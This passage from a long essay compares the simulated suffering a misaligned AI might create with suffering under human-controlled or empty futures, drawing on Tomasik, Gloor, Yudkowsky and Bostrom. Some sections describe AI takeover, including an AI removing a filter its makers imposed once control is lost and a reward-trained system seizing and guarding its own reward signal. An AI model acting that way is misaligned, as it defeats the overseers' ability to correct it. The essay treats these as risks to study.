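Stopping a misaligned AI would not prevent all the suffering it was going to cause, because something else would happen instead. Suppose the AI would run a million painful histories and people who kept control of their AI would run 400,000. Keeping control then prevents 600,000 painful histories. If people would run two million, keeping control adds a million. So the suffering under a misaligned AI has to be compared with the suffering in other futures, of which three matter most:

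- People keep control of AI and use it to settle space.
- Humanity dies out without building a powerful AI, and nobody ever settles this part of the universe.
- Humanity dies out, and aliens settle it later.

If humans went extinct without building AI, and there were no aliens, no simulations would be run, but suffering wouldn't end. A pandemic that killed every human might leave most other animals alive. If they lasted another 500 million years, they would suffer about as much as the animals in one detailed evolutionary simulation. A misaligned AI would probably wipe out the animals on Earth and on any other living planet it mined. Tomasik considers whether this would reduce suffering overall, which it might if the AI ran few simulations. But if the AI destroyed a thousand living planets, each with 500 million years of animal life ahead of it, and ran a thousand evolutionary histories, it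 would cause about as much suffering as it prevented.

### What would people simulate?

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate covers only suffering, not whether the human future would be bad overall. It leaves out any bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with everyone else. It also compares human colonisation with no colonisation, so it doesn't show whether a misaligned AI would be worse.

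His main argument is about energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, and Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's. A civilisation that captured most of its star's light could do far more computing than all the brains on Earth do now, and total suffering would rise unless very little of that computing involved it.

People would also have more reasons than a paperclip AI to run simulations. Besides running experiments, they might simulate a forest for its beauty or a dog as a pet. Tomasik thinks these simulations would be more likely to be sentient than a random alien civilisation's, because people would tend to simulate minds like their own.

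Colonisation could reduce suffering too. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts it would make up for the harm from colonisation. There may be no such animals, or they may not feel anything we recognise as pain, and many people would want to leave alien wildlife alone. It is also easier to spread life by sending a small capsule of microbes than to send a machine that can look after an ecosystem.

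The energy argument is a good reason to expect much more computing. How much of that computing would involve suffering depends on what people choose to run, and the 70% figure is one essayist's guess about that.

### Would a misaligned AI be worse?

In a 2014 essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik compares a typical misaligned AI with a human-inspired one, using numbers he calls made up. The units are arbitrary, negative numbers represent suffering, and the totals are simple sums.

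| Source | Misaligned AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and subprograms | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | | −3 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | | −0.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
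| Finding ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Simulated histories run for information belong in the second row, where human control reduces the suffering by a quarter. Tomasik attributes this reduction to human empathy, and compares it to efforts to make animal experiments less painful. But the simulations people would run for their own sake cancel that advantage. Tomasik thinks there could be a great many of these, though he doesn't think most would be horrible. Some would include things like video games with conscious monsters to kill, or a party where spiders on the ceiling are eating insects that can feel it.

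The ranking isn't robust. If people ran a fifth fewer of the simulations they value for their own sake, the human total would be about −208 and the misaligned AI's would be slightly worse. Without the last two rows, which are the most speculative, the human future would be nearly twice as bad as the misaligned AI's, at −208 compared with −110. If the misaligned AI's goal were to minimise something, such as the number of cancer cells, it might shrink the universe rather than expand it. Tomasik would then change its −100 to perhaps +50, making its total −60. He says his analysis has huge error bars. It is more useful for finding the main disagreement, over what people would simulate for pleasure, than for choosing between the two futures.

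### The case for human control

People can decide that a simulation is too cruel to run, but an AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to consider this. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that without an explicit preference against suffering, an AI would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. Such an AI would choose a painful model over a painless one that took 0.001% more computing, whereas a society willing to accept 2% more computing to avoid suffering would choose the painless one.

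So people wouldn't need to care very much, as long as painless methods were nearly as good. Gloor considers an AI that wants to fill the universe with happy simulations but also cooperates with people whose priority is to reduce suffering. He suggests that by using less painful methods and running fewer or coarser ancestor simulations, it might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause as a side effect, while giving up no more than 15% of the happy simulations. He doesn't show how he got that figure. However, some of the reduction in suffering could require no sacrifice. For instance, an AI that doesn't simulate hatchlings that die before breeding would use less computing and cause less pain.

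Sotala and Gloor credit a writer named West with the argument that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy". On this view, factory farms exist because they are the cheapest way to produce meat, and people would happily abandon them if growing meat from cells became cheaper. A rich civilisation with good technology would then have little reason to be cruel. But factory farming also shows how much cruelty people will accept in the meantime. Farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and many of the people who ate them had some idea of how the animals had lived. People might take even less care with simulated animals if they doubted that the animals could feel.

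It also matters which people are in control. Gloor gives several examples of an AI that does exactly what its makers want and still causes terrible suffering. The AI might care only about humans and ignore the animals in its ancestor simulations, or its makers might want to punish people they consider sinners. The makers might also tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to use as they like. Suppose eight billion people get one star each, and one in a million enjoys cruelty. Then 8,000 cruel people would each have a star, which by the earlier estimate could power a million human histories in about two minutes.

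*The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes the related argument that aligning AI with our current values would risk locking in our moral blind spots.

Human control therefore looks clearly better for simulations run only for information, since people could replace them with painless ones and lose little. Whether human control would reduce suffering overall is much less clear, because some people might want simulations that a paperclip AI would have no reason to run.

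### What if aliens would come instead?

The earlier example of expected value used Tomasik's numbers for rival colonisers. Colonisation by humane people is worth −0.5 and colonisation by aliens is worth −1. Let *Q* be the chance that an AI or some other uncompassionate force takes over Earth's colonisation, which would also be worth −1, and let *P* be the chance that aliens would colonise the region if we didn't. Colonising is better than staying at home if

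−*Q* − 0.5(1 − *Q*) > −*P*,

which simplifies to *P* > 0.5 + 0.5*Q*. If people were certain to keep control, *P* would have to be above 0.5. At Tomasik's *Q* of 0.5, it has to be above 0.75, and at a *Q* of 0.9, above 0.95. He suspects that 0.5 is too low for *Q*, because Earth has changed hands so many times already. He also finds it hard to justify a *P* above 0.75 when nobody knows why the sky looks empty.

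This treats a misaligned AI as exactly as bad as aliens. In another version, Tomasik gives the AI's colonisation its own value, *H*, and assumes that aliens lose control of their AIs as often as we do. Colonising is then better if

*QH* − 0.5(1 − *Q*) > *P*(*QH* − (1 − *Q*)).

With *Q* at 0.5, the condition becomes *P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1). Even if a misaligned AI caused no suffering (*H* = 0), *P* would have to be above 0.5. The threshold is again 0.75 when *H* is −1, and about 0.95 when *H* is −10. The worse a misaligned AI would be, the more certain we must be that aliens are coming before it makes sense to risk creating one ourselves.

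These thresholds depend on the guess that humane people would cause half as much suffering as aliens. With *Q* at 0.1, the threshold in the simpler version would fall from 0.55 to 0.19 if they caused only a tenth as much. If people prevented more suffering than they caused and *Q* were small enough, colonising could be worthwhile even in an empty universe.

We also can't use the inequality to decide whether to make AI safer. If someone is going to colonise space from Earth anyway, reducing *Q* from 0.5 to 0.4 improves the expected outcome from −0.75 to −0.7. So a person who wished that nobody would leave Earth could still support work on keeping AI under control.

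### Can a partial success be worse than failure?

An AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one that maximises paperclips. For example, an AI meant to create billions of happy simulated people might save computing by leaving out some detail in their brains. The simulated people might then be mentally ill, or terrified by a world that doesn't make sense to them, and the AI would keep making more. A paperclip maximiser is very unlikely to do this, because creating people isn't one of its goals. Tomasik thinks the risk may be highest when researchers know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not enough to stay in control.

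To illustrate, suppose a misaligned AI would cause 100 units of suffering and a controlled one 50, with an even chance of each. The expected suffering is 75. Safety research then cuts the chance of a misaligned AI to 30% and raises the chance of a controlled one to 68%, but leaves a 2% chance of a near miss that causes *x* units. The expected suffering is now

0.3 × 100 + 0.68 × 50 + 0.02*x* = 64 + 0.02*x*.

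The research reduces suffering only if *x* is below 550. Above that, a near miss is more than five and a half times as bad as a misaligned AI, and the research increases suffering. These numbers are invented, but a near miss could easily be that bad, because the AI would deliberately fill the universe with people who would suffer, even though it didn't intend their suffering.

This is a reason to work first on the mistakes that would have the worst results, not to give up on safety research. Sotala and Gloor still recommend general work on aligning AI with human values, because most people don't want enormous amounts of suffering and an AI that shared their values would prevent it. Gloor thinks avoiding the worst mistakes should be easier than creating a utopia, which requires getting everything right. Few people have tried either, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says in its beginner's guide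 that research on reducing s-risks began only recently.

### Could a test rule out simulated people?

In the December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should check its models before running them. A *nonperson predicate* is a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a program. The AI would run a program only if the test returned "definitely not a person". The test may return "don't know" even for a spreadsheet, but it must never clear a program that is a person.

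Such a test wouldn't require a complete theory of consciousness. But it would have to clear programs that were good enough for the AI to do its job, since a test that rejected every program would be safe but useless. The formula for predicting rabbit numbers should pass easily. It is much harder to say whether a model in which each rabbit has a memory and a set of fears should pass.

Checking how much computation a program uses wouldn't help much. The very simple neuron model described earlier takes 1,000 operations per neuron per second, so simulating a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would take 7 × 10^10 operations per second, which a modern phone can do. A test that cleared only programs too small to simulate a mouse brain would delay a lot of ordinary software.

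Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital gives three reasons why a good test would be hard to build:

- Philosophers disagree deeply about which programs are conscious. Even a partial list of safe ones would require knowing something that every conscious program must have.
- Harmless-looking programs can contain almost anything. A program that simulates gravity seems safe, but with enough planets in the right arrangement, the planets could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person.
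- An AI that needs accurate predictions will look for the best method the test still allows. That method is unusually likely to be a person in some form the test's designers never thought of.

A commenter there points out that the test could itself do harm, because running the program to ask whether it is conscious may create a person before there is an answer. Asking an AI to solve the problem has a similar drawback, because the AI might simulate philosophers to predict what they would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought.

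Yudkowsky admitted in the 2008 post that he had no such test, apart from trivial ones.

Even a perfect nonperson test would clear a simulated mouse, because a mouse isn't a person. Nearly all the suffering in an evolutionary simulation would be in animals like mice, so the test would need to rule out suffering instead of personhood. That would leave fewer programs for the AI to use. And if consciousness comes in degrees, as Tomasik believes, someone would have to decide how much feeling to allow.

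The more basic problem is that a misaligned AI would have no reason to use the test. People who kept control of their AI could use the test to find out which of their simulations were safe, but after a takeover it would protect no one unless the AI's goals included using it.

### Could an AI avoid thinking about other minds?

Another approach is to design AIs that don't model minds in detail, as Yudkowsky suggests in *Mindcrime*. For example, an AI that designs solar panels doesn't need to know what its engineers fear. He thinks some very important tasks might be possible without detailed models of people, so a limited AI could do those while researchers kept working on the rest.

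The same approach could apply to distant civilisations, whose histories an AI might simulate to learn about rivals. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends this mainly for safety, because the AI's model might contain a hostile superintelligence. Companies would be easier to persuade to adopt this restriction than a test for suffering, because even a company that doesn't care about simulated animals wouldn't want a hostile superintelligence on its computers.

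However, it would prevent scientists from using the AI to test explanations of Fermi's paradox by simulating other planets, as Saad suggests. It would also be hard to say exactly what to forbid. An AI that studies the chemistry of young planets isn't thinking about aliens, but its reasoning might lead to them in a few steps.

An AI that could lose galaxies to a rival would also have a reason to get around any rule against thinking about rivals. If the rule is only a filter that its makers put on its work, the AI can remove the filter once they have lost control. It would then have far more computing power than before, so the rule would stop applying just when the AI became able to simulate evolution. An AI that wanted to obey the rule for its own sake would keep it, but its makers have already failed to give it a goal that it keeps.

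### Could some concern survive a failure?

An AI might end up with the wrong main goal and still care slightly about suffering. Suppose it wants to maximise

*U* = *N* − *λS*,

where *N* is the number of paperclips, *S* is the amount of suffering and *λ* is the weight it gives to suffering. If a painless simulation costs it *c* paperclips and prevents *s* units of suffering, it will choose the painless one whenever *λs* is greater than *c*. With a cost of a million paperclips and 10^15 units of suffering to prevent, *λ* only has to be above one in a billion. The AI would still kill us, but it would simulate histories painlessly if it could.

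The difficulty is defining *S*. If the definition covered only creatures that cry out, the AI could save paperclips by simulating silent ones. A mistake that changed the minus sign to a plus would make the AI create suffering on purpose. Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to guard against this by never giving an AI a full description of what humans value, so that reversing its goal wouldn't lead it to the things we find worst. That proposal conflicts with teaching an AI to care about suffering, which requires telling it what suffering is.

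An opponent could also extort an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to create suffering minds, as described earlier. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem for *fallback goals*, which an AI would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety checks. They think a fallback goal should be simple and modest, but they warn against making it to reduce suffering, at least where there are several superintelligences.

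An AI with a modest fallback goal, such as keeping one room at 20 degrees, would still have plenty of resources left over for simulating possible attackers, like the AI that guards a single paperclip. Gloor thinks a system trained on rewards could end up in the same position if it seized control of its own reward signal and then protected it for ever, and he suggests concentrating safety work on such systems for that reason. A better fallback might be to keep the room at 20 degrees until Friday and then shut down, because an AI that cares about nothing after Friday would have no use for a survey of alien civilisations.

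Gloor also suggests *dummy goals* for early experiments. Researchers would test their systems on a goal that was easy to program and hard enough that they could measure progress, but that would do relatively little harm if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. This precaution takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to define suffering, but researchers would have to agree to use such goals before they thought there was any danger. He admits that these ideas are harder to introduce in projects that aren't worried about safety, and those may be the projects most likely to lose control.

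All of this also assumes that makers can write down an AI's goals. Companies train today's language models on examples and feedback, and these models have no separate formula for their goals to which *λS* could be added. Companies could train a model to avoid causing suffering, but they couldn't be sure that it would still do so if the rest of its training failed.

### What could rules do?

Governments could regulate sentient simulations much as many of them regulate animal experiments. Scientists who work with animals are often expected to replace them where possible, use fewer of them, and reduce the pain of those they use. All three would work for simulated histories. Governments could require researchers to show that a formula or a coarse model wouldn't answer their question. The sampling method described earlier would cut the number of runs. The simulator could switch off an animal's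 pain once the animal was certain to die, if this didn't affect the results.

The rules would need to be written for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that our current norms wouldn't always be appropriate for beings so different from us. For example, a law against ending a simulated life might force a laboratory to keep a painful simulation running.

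Enforcement would be difficult because a computer simulating a starving deer looks like any other computer. Inspectors would need access to the programs, and they would again need a test for which ones could suffer. They would also have to monitor colonies many light years away. Saad gives a universal human ban a 5% chance, so the rules would probably have gaps. A partial ban could still help, but most of the suffering might come from the few places that ignored it.

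Existing measures on AI welfare don't address the suffering of simulated creatures. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare that matters. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Neither measure would help a creature that one of those models simulated. A 2024 law in the US state of Utah stops public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. The state could still protect simulated animals, since cruelty laws already protect real animals that aren't legal persons.

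*The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes checking whether existing policy ideas, most of which are about security or extinction, would also reduce suffering, and changing those that wouldn't. That might be easier than passing a separate law. If a government already required companies to report very large computing projects, it could also ask whether those projects simulate nervous systems.

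Tomasik advises people worried about suffering to bargain with supporters of space colonisation. They would stop opposing colonisation in exchange for safeguards against painful simulations. Suppose opponents had a 1% chance of stopping colonisation, but a 30% chance of winning safeguards that prevented half the suffering. The bargain would prevent 15% of the suffering on average, compared with 1% for opposition. He adds that the two sides will have to deal with each other repeatedly, and the most successful players in repeated games tend not to turn hostile first. The safeguards would bind only people and the AIs that obey people, so the bargain would give both sides a reason to keep AI under control.

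## Does this suffering outweigh the other stakes of existential risk?

A misaligned AI that took over would probably kill everyone alive and prevent every later human life. Writers on existential risk usually consider the second loss much greater. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If he is right, the suffering in the simulations has to be compared with the lost future as well as with the deaths.

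### How many lives would be lost?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that the future could contain 10^58 or more lives. He imagines probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and surround the stars they reach with solar collectors. The collectors power computers that run human minds in virtual worlds, each for 100 subjective years. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on the chapter, gives the total computing available as 10^85 operations, or 10^27 per life. The estimate assumes that aliens have not already occupied these stars.

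One human history holds about 10^11 lives, so a million simulated ones hold 10^17. That is about 12 million times the 8 × 10^9 people alive today, but 10^41 times smaller than 10^58. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good, and every simulated life is miserable, the AI would have to run 10^47 human histories to match the loss of 10^58 happy lives. Even that number may be too low, because many simulated people might be glad to be alive. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders would expect.

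Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, the 10^17 lives in a million simulated histories equal the loss from a delay of about 17 minutes.

The answer changes a great deal if the human future would have been smaller. The first three rows of the table use estimates from Bostrom's 2013 paper, and the last uses the figure from his book. Dividing each figure by 10^11 gives the number of histories.

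| Human future that the AI prevents | Lives | Histories to match it | Histories if one bad life cancels a million good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 100,000 | Less than one |
| Biological humans across space | 10^32 | 10^21 | 10^15 |
| Digital minds, 2013 estimate | 10^52 | 10^41 | 10^35 |
| Digital minds, 2014 estimate | 10^58 | 10^47 | 10^41 |

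If people would never have left Earth, a million simulated histories would outweigh everything they lost. But anyone who prefers the smaller estimates needs a reason that doesn't also rule out the suffering. The last two rows count digital minds, and the people in the simulations are digital minds too. Someone who thinks digital minds feel nothing should drop those rows, but should also conclude that nobody in the simulations suffers. Anyone who uses the first row and still counts the suffering would have to expect people to stay on Earth in biological bodies even though digital minds could live and feel.

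The AI and the humans would also have the same stars available. At the high estimate of 1.5 × 10^37 operations per history, 10^47 histories would take about 15% of Bostrom's 10^85 operations. An AI that runs simulations only for information has no reason to use anywhere near that many. For an AI with 10^22 stars, the earlier formula for how many histories are worth running gives about 2 × 10^21 human histories, which is too few by a factor of 5 × 10^25. Evolutionary simulations narrow the gap. The same AI would run about 1.7 × 10^16 of them, and if animals count in proportion to their neurons, these contain as much experience as 2 × 10^26 human histories, which is still too little by a factor of 5 × 10^20.

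A civilisation that wanted happy lives would keep creating them until it ran out of energy, whereas an AI running simulations to answer a question would stop once it had the answer. The simulations are therefore unlikely to contain as many lives as the happy lives that were lost, unless the AI sought an enormous amount of information.

Counting lives may be the wrong way to measure the loss. One commenter on an online copy of Bostrom's passage says that future minds might be immortal, easy to copy and capable of far greater pleasure than ours, or might form swarms with no separate individual lives. The commenter agrees that the future could be huge, but thinks Bostrom's figure gives a false sense of precision about something we hardly understand.

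Yudkowsky says in his Arbital entry on mind crime that an AI's models of living people wouldn't be an astronomical disaster, however terrible the harm, because he assumes humanity's descendants would still get the galaxies. A million models of each of seven billion people would be 7 × 10^15 minds, or 7% of the number in a million histories. One option he lists is to ignore mind crime until people begin to settle other stars, since avoiding it sooner may not be worth a significant drop in the chance of success. This reasoning applies to people who might cause suffering while trying to build a safe AI, but not to a misaligned AI, which would cause the suffering and also take the galaxies.

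### What do different moral views imply?

Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness and give the two equal weight. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians might therefore accept astronomical suffering if it were the only way to get even more happiness. A takeover followed by a million simulated human histories prevents 10^58 happy lives and adds 10^17 miserable ones, so on this view the simulations barely affect the total. They still make the takeover slightly worse than a pandemic that kills everyone, since an empty future is worth zero and the simulations bring the value below zero.

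A suffering-focused view gives more weight to the miserable lives. Let *w* be the number of happy lives needed to make up for one miserable life. The number of histories needed to match the loss is then

10^47/*w*.

If *w* is 1,000, the AI has to run 10^44 histories. For a million histories to be enough, *w* has to be 10^41.

But anyone who accepts such a weight must also apply it to the human future. Among 10^58 lives, 10^17 miserable ones, or one in 10^41, would then cancel out the happiness of all the rest. No civilisation is likely to keep misery that rare, so the human future would be bad on balance and losing it would be no loss. Even if *w* is only 1,000, a human future in which more than about one life in a thousand is miserable is worse than nothing. For nearly every weight, either the lost lives far outweigh the suffering in a million simulated histories or the human future wasn't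 worth having.

So people with strongly suffering-focused views need to compare the suffering in the AI's future with the suffering in a human one, rather than with 10^58 happy lives. Tomasik's tables showed how easily the ranking of the two futures changes. The same applies to people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Simulated histories would contain torture and animals being eaten alive, but a human civilisation spread over billions of galaxies might contain them too.

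*Prioritarians* think that helping someone matters more the worse off they are. This favours the simulated animals and prisoners, but often not by enough to outweigh the lost lives. If a prioritarian gives ten times as much weight to improving a miserable life as to improving a happy one by the same amount, a gap of 10^41 shrinks only to 10^40. The simulations would outweigh the lost lives only if the worst off had close to absolute priority, and then the worst lives in a human future would have the same priority.

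Some people don't think it matters that happy people are never born. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the condition afterwards. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad because of what is missing, including all the lives people could have had.

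On an equivalence view, the stake in extinction is 8 × 10^9 deaths, not 10^58 future lives. A million simulated human histories would contain about 12 million people for each person the AI kills, and even one history would contain 12. The simulations would therefore easily be the greater harm, if the simulated lives are bad and it is wrong to create them. But equivalence views are about extinction, so they don't settle whether creating a miserable life is bad. To conclude that the simulations are worse, their supporters need to add the claim that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, while nobody misses out when a happy life doesn't begin.

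It is hard to turn that asymmetry into a consistent theory. If creating a happy person is always neutral, then a world with an extra person whose happiness is 5 is exactly as good as a world without her, and so is a world in which her happiness is 10. The two worlds that include her should then be equally good, but the second is better for her. Sotala and Gloor note that the philosophers David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid this problem. On their views, adding a life is neutral if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires at all and bad otherwise, so almost every one of the 10^58 lives would count as a harm.

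Benatar's view leads to what Torres calls *pro-extinctionism*, the position that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Most of its supporters still condemn any means of extinction that causes suffering or cuts lives short. By their standards, a misaligned AI would be particularly bad, because it would kill people against their will and might then create 10^17 new people who would suffer.

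Not all further-loss views count lives, either. Some people think extinction would be bad because it would leave projects such as a complete theory of the universe unfinished, or because humans may be the only moral agents in existence. These losses don't grow with the number of people who might have lived, so 10^58 doesn't apply to them. It isn't obvious how to weigh an unfinished science against the suffering of a trillion starving animals.

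On a rights-based view, people who never exist have no rights to violate, so the victims are the people the AI kills and the minds it makes suffer. Sotala and Gloor suggest that severe, inescapable suffering could violate rights to meaningful autonomy and decent treatment. If numbers matter, the simulated victims outweigh the dead, but many rights theories don't add up violations this way. Whether an evolutionary simulation violates any rights depends mainly on whether animals have them.

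Rights also limit what anyone may do about the problem. On most such views, it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, and certainly wrong to end humanity to protect simulated animals. An AI's builders would have a duty not to create something likely to kill people or torture minds. They couldn't excuse a reckless gamble by pointing to the 10^58 lives that might follow if it went well.

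### Would minds made for pleasure or pain matter more?

A civilisation could also create minds whose only purpose was to feel. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) uses *hedonium* to mean computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and *dolorium* to mean the equivalent for pain. He argues that if a civilisation used more than a trivial share of its energy on either, the feelings of animals, people and ordinary computations would hardly affect the total pleasure and pain. An AI's simulated histories count as ordinary computations here because the AI designs them to produce information.

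Suppose hedonium yields a million times as much feeling per joule as a simulated history. A civilisation that used one part in 100,000 of its energy for hedonium would produce ten times as much feeling as if it had used all its energy for histories. The figure of a million is only an illustration, but evolution shaped animals to survive and breed, so there is no reason to expect them to produce much feeling per joule.

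Shulman expects the maximum pleasure per joule to equal the maximum pain per joule. If so, the balance of feeling in the galaxy depends on whether agents make more pleasure or more pain. He thinks even weak benevolence could tip it towards pleasure, as could a few agents who chose to turn themselves into hedonium.

Under a misaligned AI, however, there might be nobody to make optimised happiness or suffering. A paperclip maximiser has no use for either, and it wouldn't let anyone else use its energy for them. Sotala and Gloor similarly say that Shulman's argument makes a future with more unhappy than happy lives unlikely, unless one uncaring AI controls everything and prevents optimised happiness. Simulated histories could then remain the main source of feeling in the AI's future, though they would contain far less of it than a galaxy of hedonium. For a classical utilitarian, Shulman's argument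 makes the lost human future more valuable, so the simulations matter even less by comparison.

It also raises the worse possibility that someone makes dolorium to extort an opponent who cares about suffering. In the earlier estimate, an AI with 10^22 stars would use less than one part in 10^16 of its resources on evolutionary histories. If dolorium were a million times as intense per joule, less than one star's energy would produce as much suffering as all those histories. A suffering-focused person might therefore worry more about such threats, even if they are rare, than about common experiments.

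Gwern, commenting on Shulman's post, questions whether pleasure would take as few resources to produce as pain, arguing that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, while intense pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman replies that pain signals damage in evolved bodies, where damage is easy to detect at a particular spot, but an artificial mind need not work that way. This is a good reply if someone is free to design the mind from scratch, but it doesn't apply to a simulated mouse, whose feelings would come from evolution.

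Another commenter doubts that anyone would make much hedonium or dolorium. If many groups compete for space, those that use their energy to feel good will lose to those that use it to reproduce. The two would also tend to appear together, since a threat to create suffering is most effective against groups that care about pleasure and pain. In a future run by agents who care only about survival, both could be rare, so ordinary computations might matter after all.

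Knutsson (2017) objects that Shulman's comparison may be meaningless. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, which nobody can answer without knowing what a unit of fear is. Pleasure and pain have the same problem. One proposal is to define a unit as the smallest difference that a subject notices, but then a machine could register a vast number of tiny differences without feeling anything we would call agony. Knutsson adds that even if the two kinds of hardware were equally efficient once built, dolorium might be easier to design.

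This objection also applies to the comparison with 10^58 happy lives, which assumed that a bad life and a good life can be the same size. We can avoid defining units by asking people which trade-offs they would accept, such as how many extra happy years would make up for a day of torture. Their answers give usable values of *w*, but these will vary widely from person to person. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment. On that view, hedonium would be no better than a perfectly contented mind, and no quantity of it could make up for dolorium.

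### Would this change which risks come first?

A takeover by a misaligned AI would cause both the lost lives and the simulated suffering, so preventing it would avert both. The simulations matter when setting priorities among existential risks, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could also end humanity but would not lead to these simulations.

Bostrom recommends a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule groups all existential catastrophes together, so it doesn't distinguish between an empty universe and one full of painful simulations.

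Let a good human future be worth 1, extinction without simulations 0, and a takeover with simulations −*k*. Suppose one policy leaves a 10% chance of takeover and another leaves a 10.1% chance of extinction in a pandemic, and everything goes well otherwise. The first policy is worth 0.9 − 0.1*k* and the second is worth 0.899. Maxipok favours the first, but the second is better if *k* is above 0.01, which means the simulations are more than 1% as bad as losing the human future.

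For a classical utilitarian who expects a million human histories, *k* is 10^−41, and the simulations give no practical reason to put AI ahead of pandemics, though there may be other reasons, such as a higher probability of takeover. Someone with an equivalence view who counts created misery would compare the 8 × 10^9 victims of a pandemic that killed everyone with the roughly 10^17 victims of a takeover followed by a million human histories. Reducing the chance of such a takeover by one in a million would then be worth about 12 times as much as preventing an otherwise certain extinction from disease. Very few people would accept that result, and even many who think unborn happy people are no loss would reject it.

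Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* argues that s-risks are a reason to focus on AI over other known sources of existential risk. This is plausible even apart from simulated histories, because AI could also create suffering workers or threaten to torture minds, and a virus could do neither. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes the related point that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

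On a suffering-focused view, a takeover can therefore be worse than plain extinction. Sotala and Gloor compare this with personal fates worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients in which most said being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, would be worse than dying. The patients were making predictions about conditions they might not have experienced. Still, some people in terrible conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal, which suggests they judge death to be better.

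Suffering-focused people still have reasons not to welcome a pandemic. Nearly every moral view condemns mass killing, and it's unclear from Tomasik's estimates whether an empty Earth would reduce suffering, since aliens might settle the region later. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces one kind of risk without increasing the other, to avoid conflict between people with different values. Research that prevents an AI takeover without making a near miss more likely would be one example. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI should be a priority both for people who want to reduce suffering and for people who want the best possible future.

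Classical utilitarians and suffering-focused people might still divide their efforts differently within AI safety. A classical utilitarian would care most about raising the chance of a good future, say from 90% to 91%. A suffering-focused person might prefer to reduce the suffering that failures cause, perhaps by working on dummy goals or on ways to keep an AI from modelling minds. The classical utilitarian would see little value in a safeguard that halved the suffering after a takeover but did nothing to prevent one, while the suffering-focused person might spend their whole budget on it.

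### Should a tiny chance of a vast outcome decide?

Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk uses very small probabilities. He supposes that there is only a 1% chance that his 2013 estimate of 10^52 digital lives is right. Even so, he says, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs give an even bigger number. That reduction is 10^−20, so the expected gain is

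0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives,

which is ten billion times more than the 10^20 that he states.

*Fanaticism*, in philosophy, is the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger good would be better. A corresponding view applies to harms. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), the host imagines a stranger who demands a million dollars and threatens to make 10^40 simulated minds suffer if he doesn't get it. For someone who gives the threat a probability of 10^−20, the expected number of suffering minds if they refuse is 10^20, so a strict fanatic would pay.

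The host thinks we can ignore the stranger because the probability is so low, but it is hard to say exactly how low a probability must be before we can ignore it. It seems sensible to give up one thousandth of your chance of winning a prize if the prize becomes ten times as good. But if you make the same trade about 23,000 times, your chance of winning falls to one in ten billion, and you are now a fanatic. To avoid this, you have to refuse at least one trade, even though each one looks as good as the last.

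Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble when many people could act together. If a million people can each reduce the chance of disaster by one in a billion, together they can reduce it by one in a thousand. But if each person ignores their own contribution as too small to matter, nobody will act. Similar reasoning explains why it can make sense to vote.

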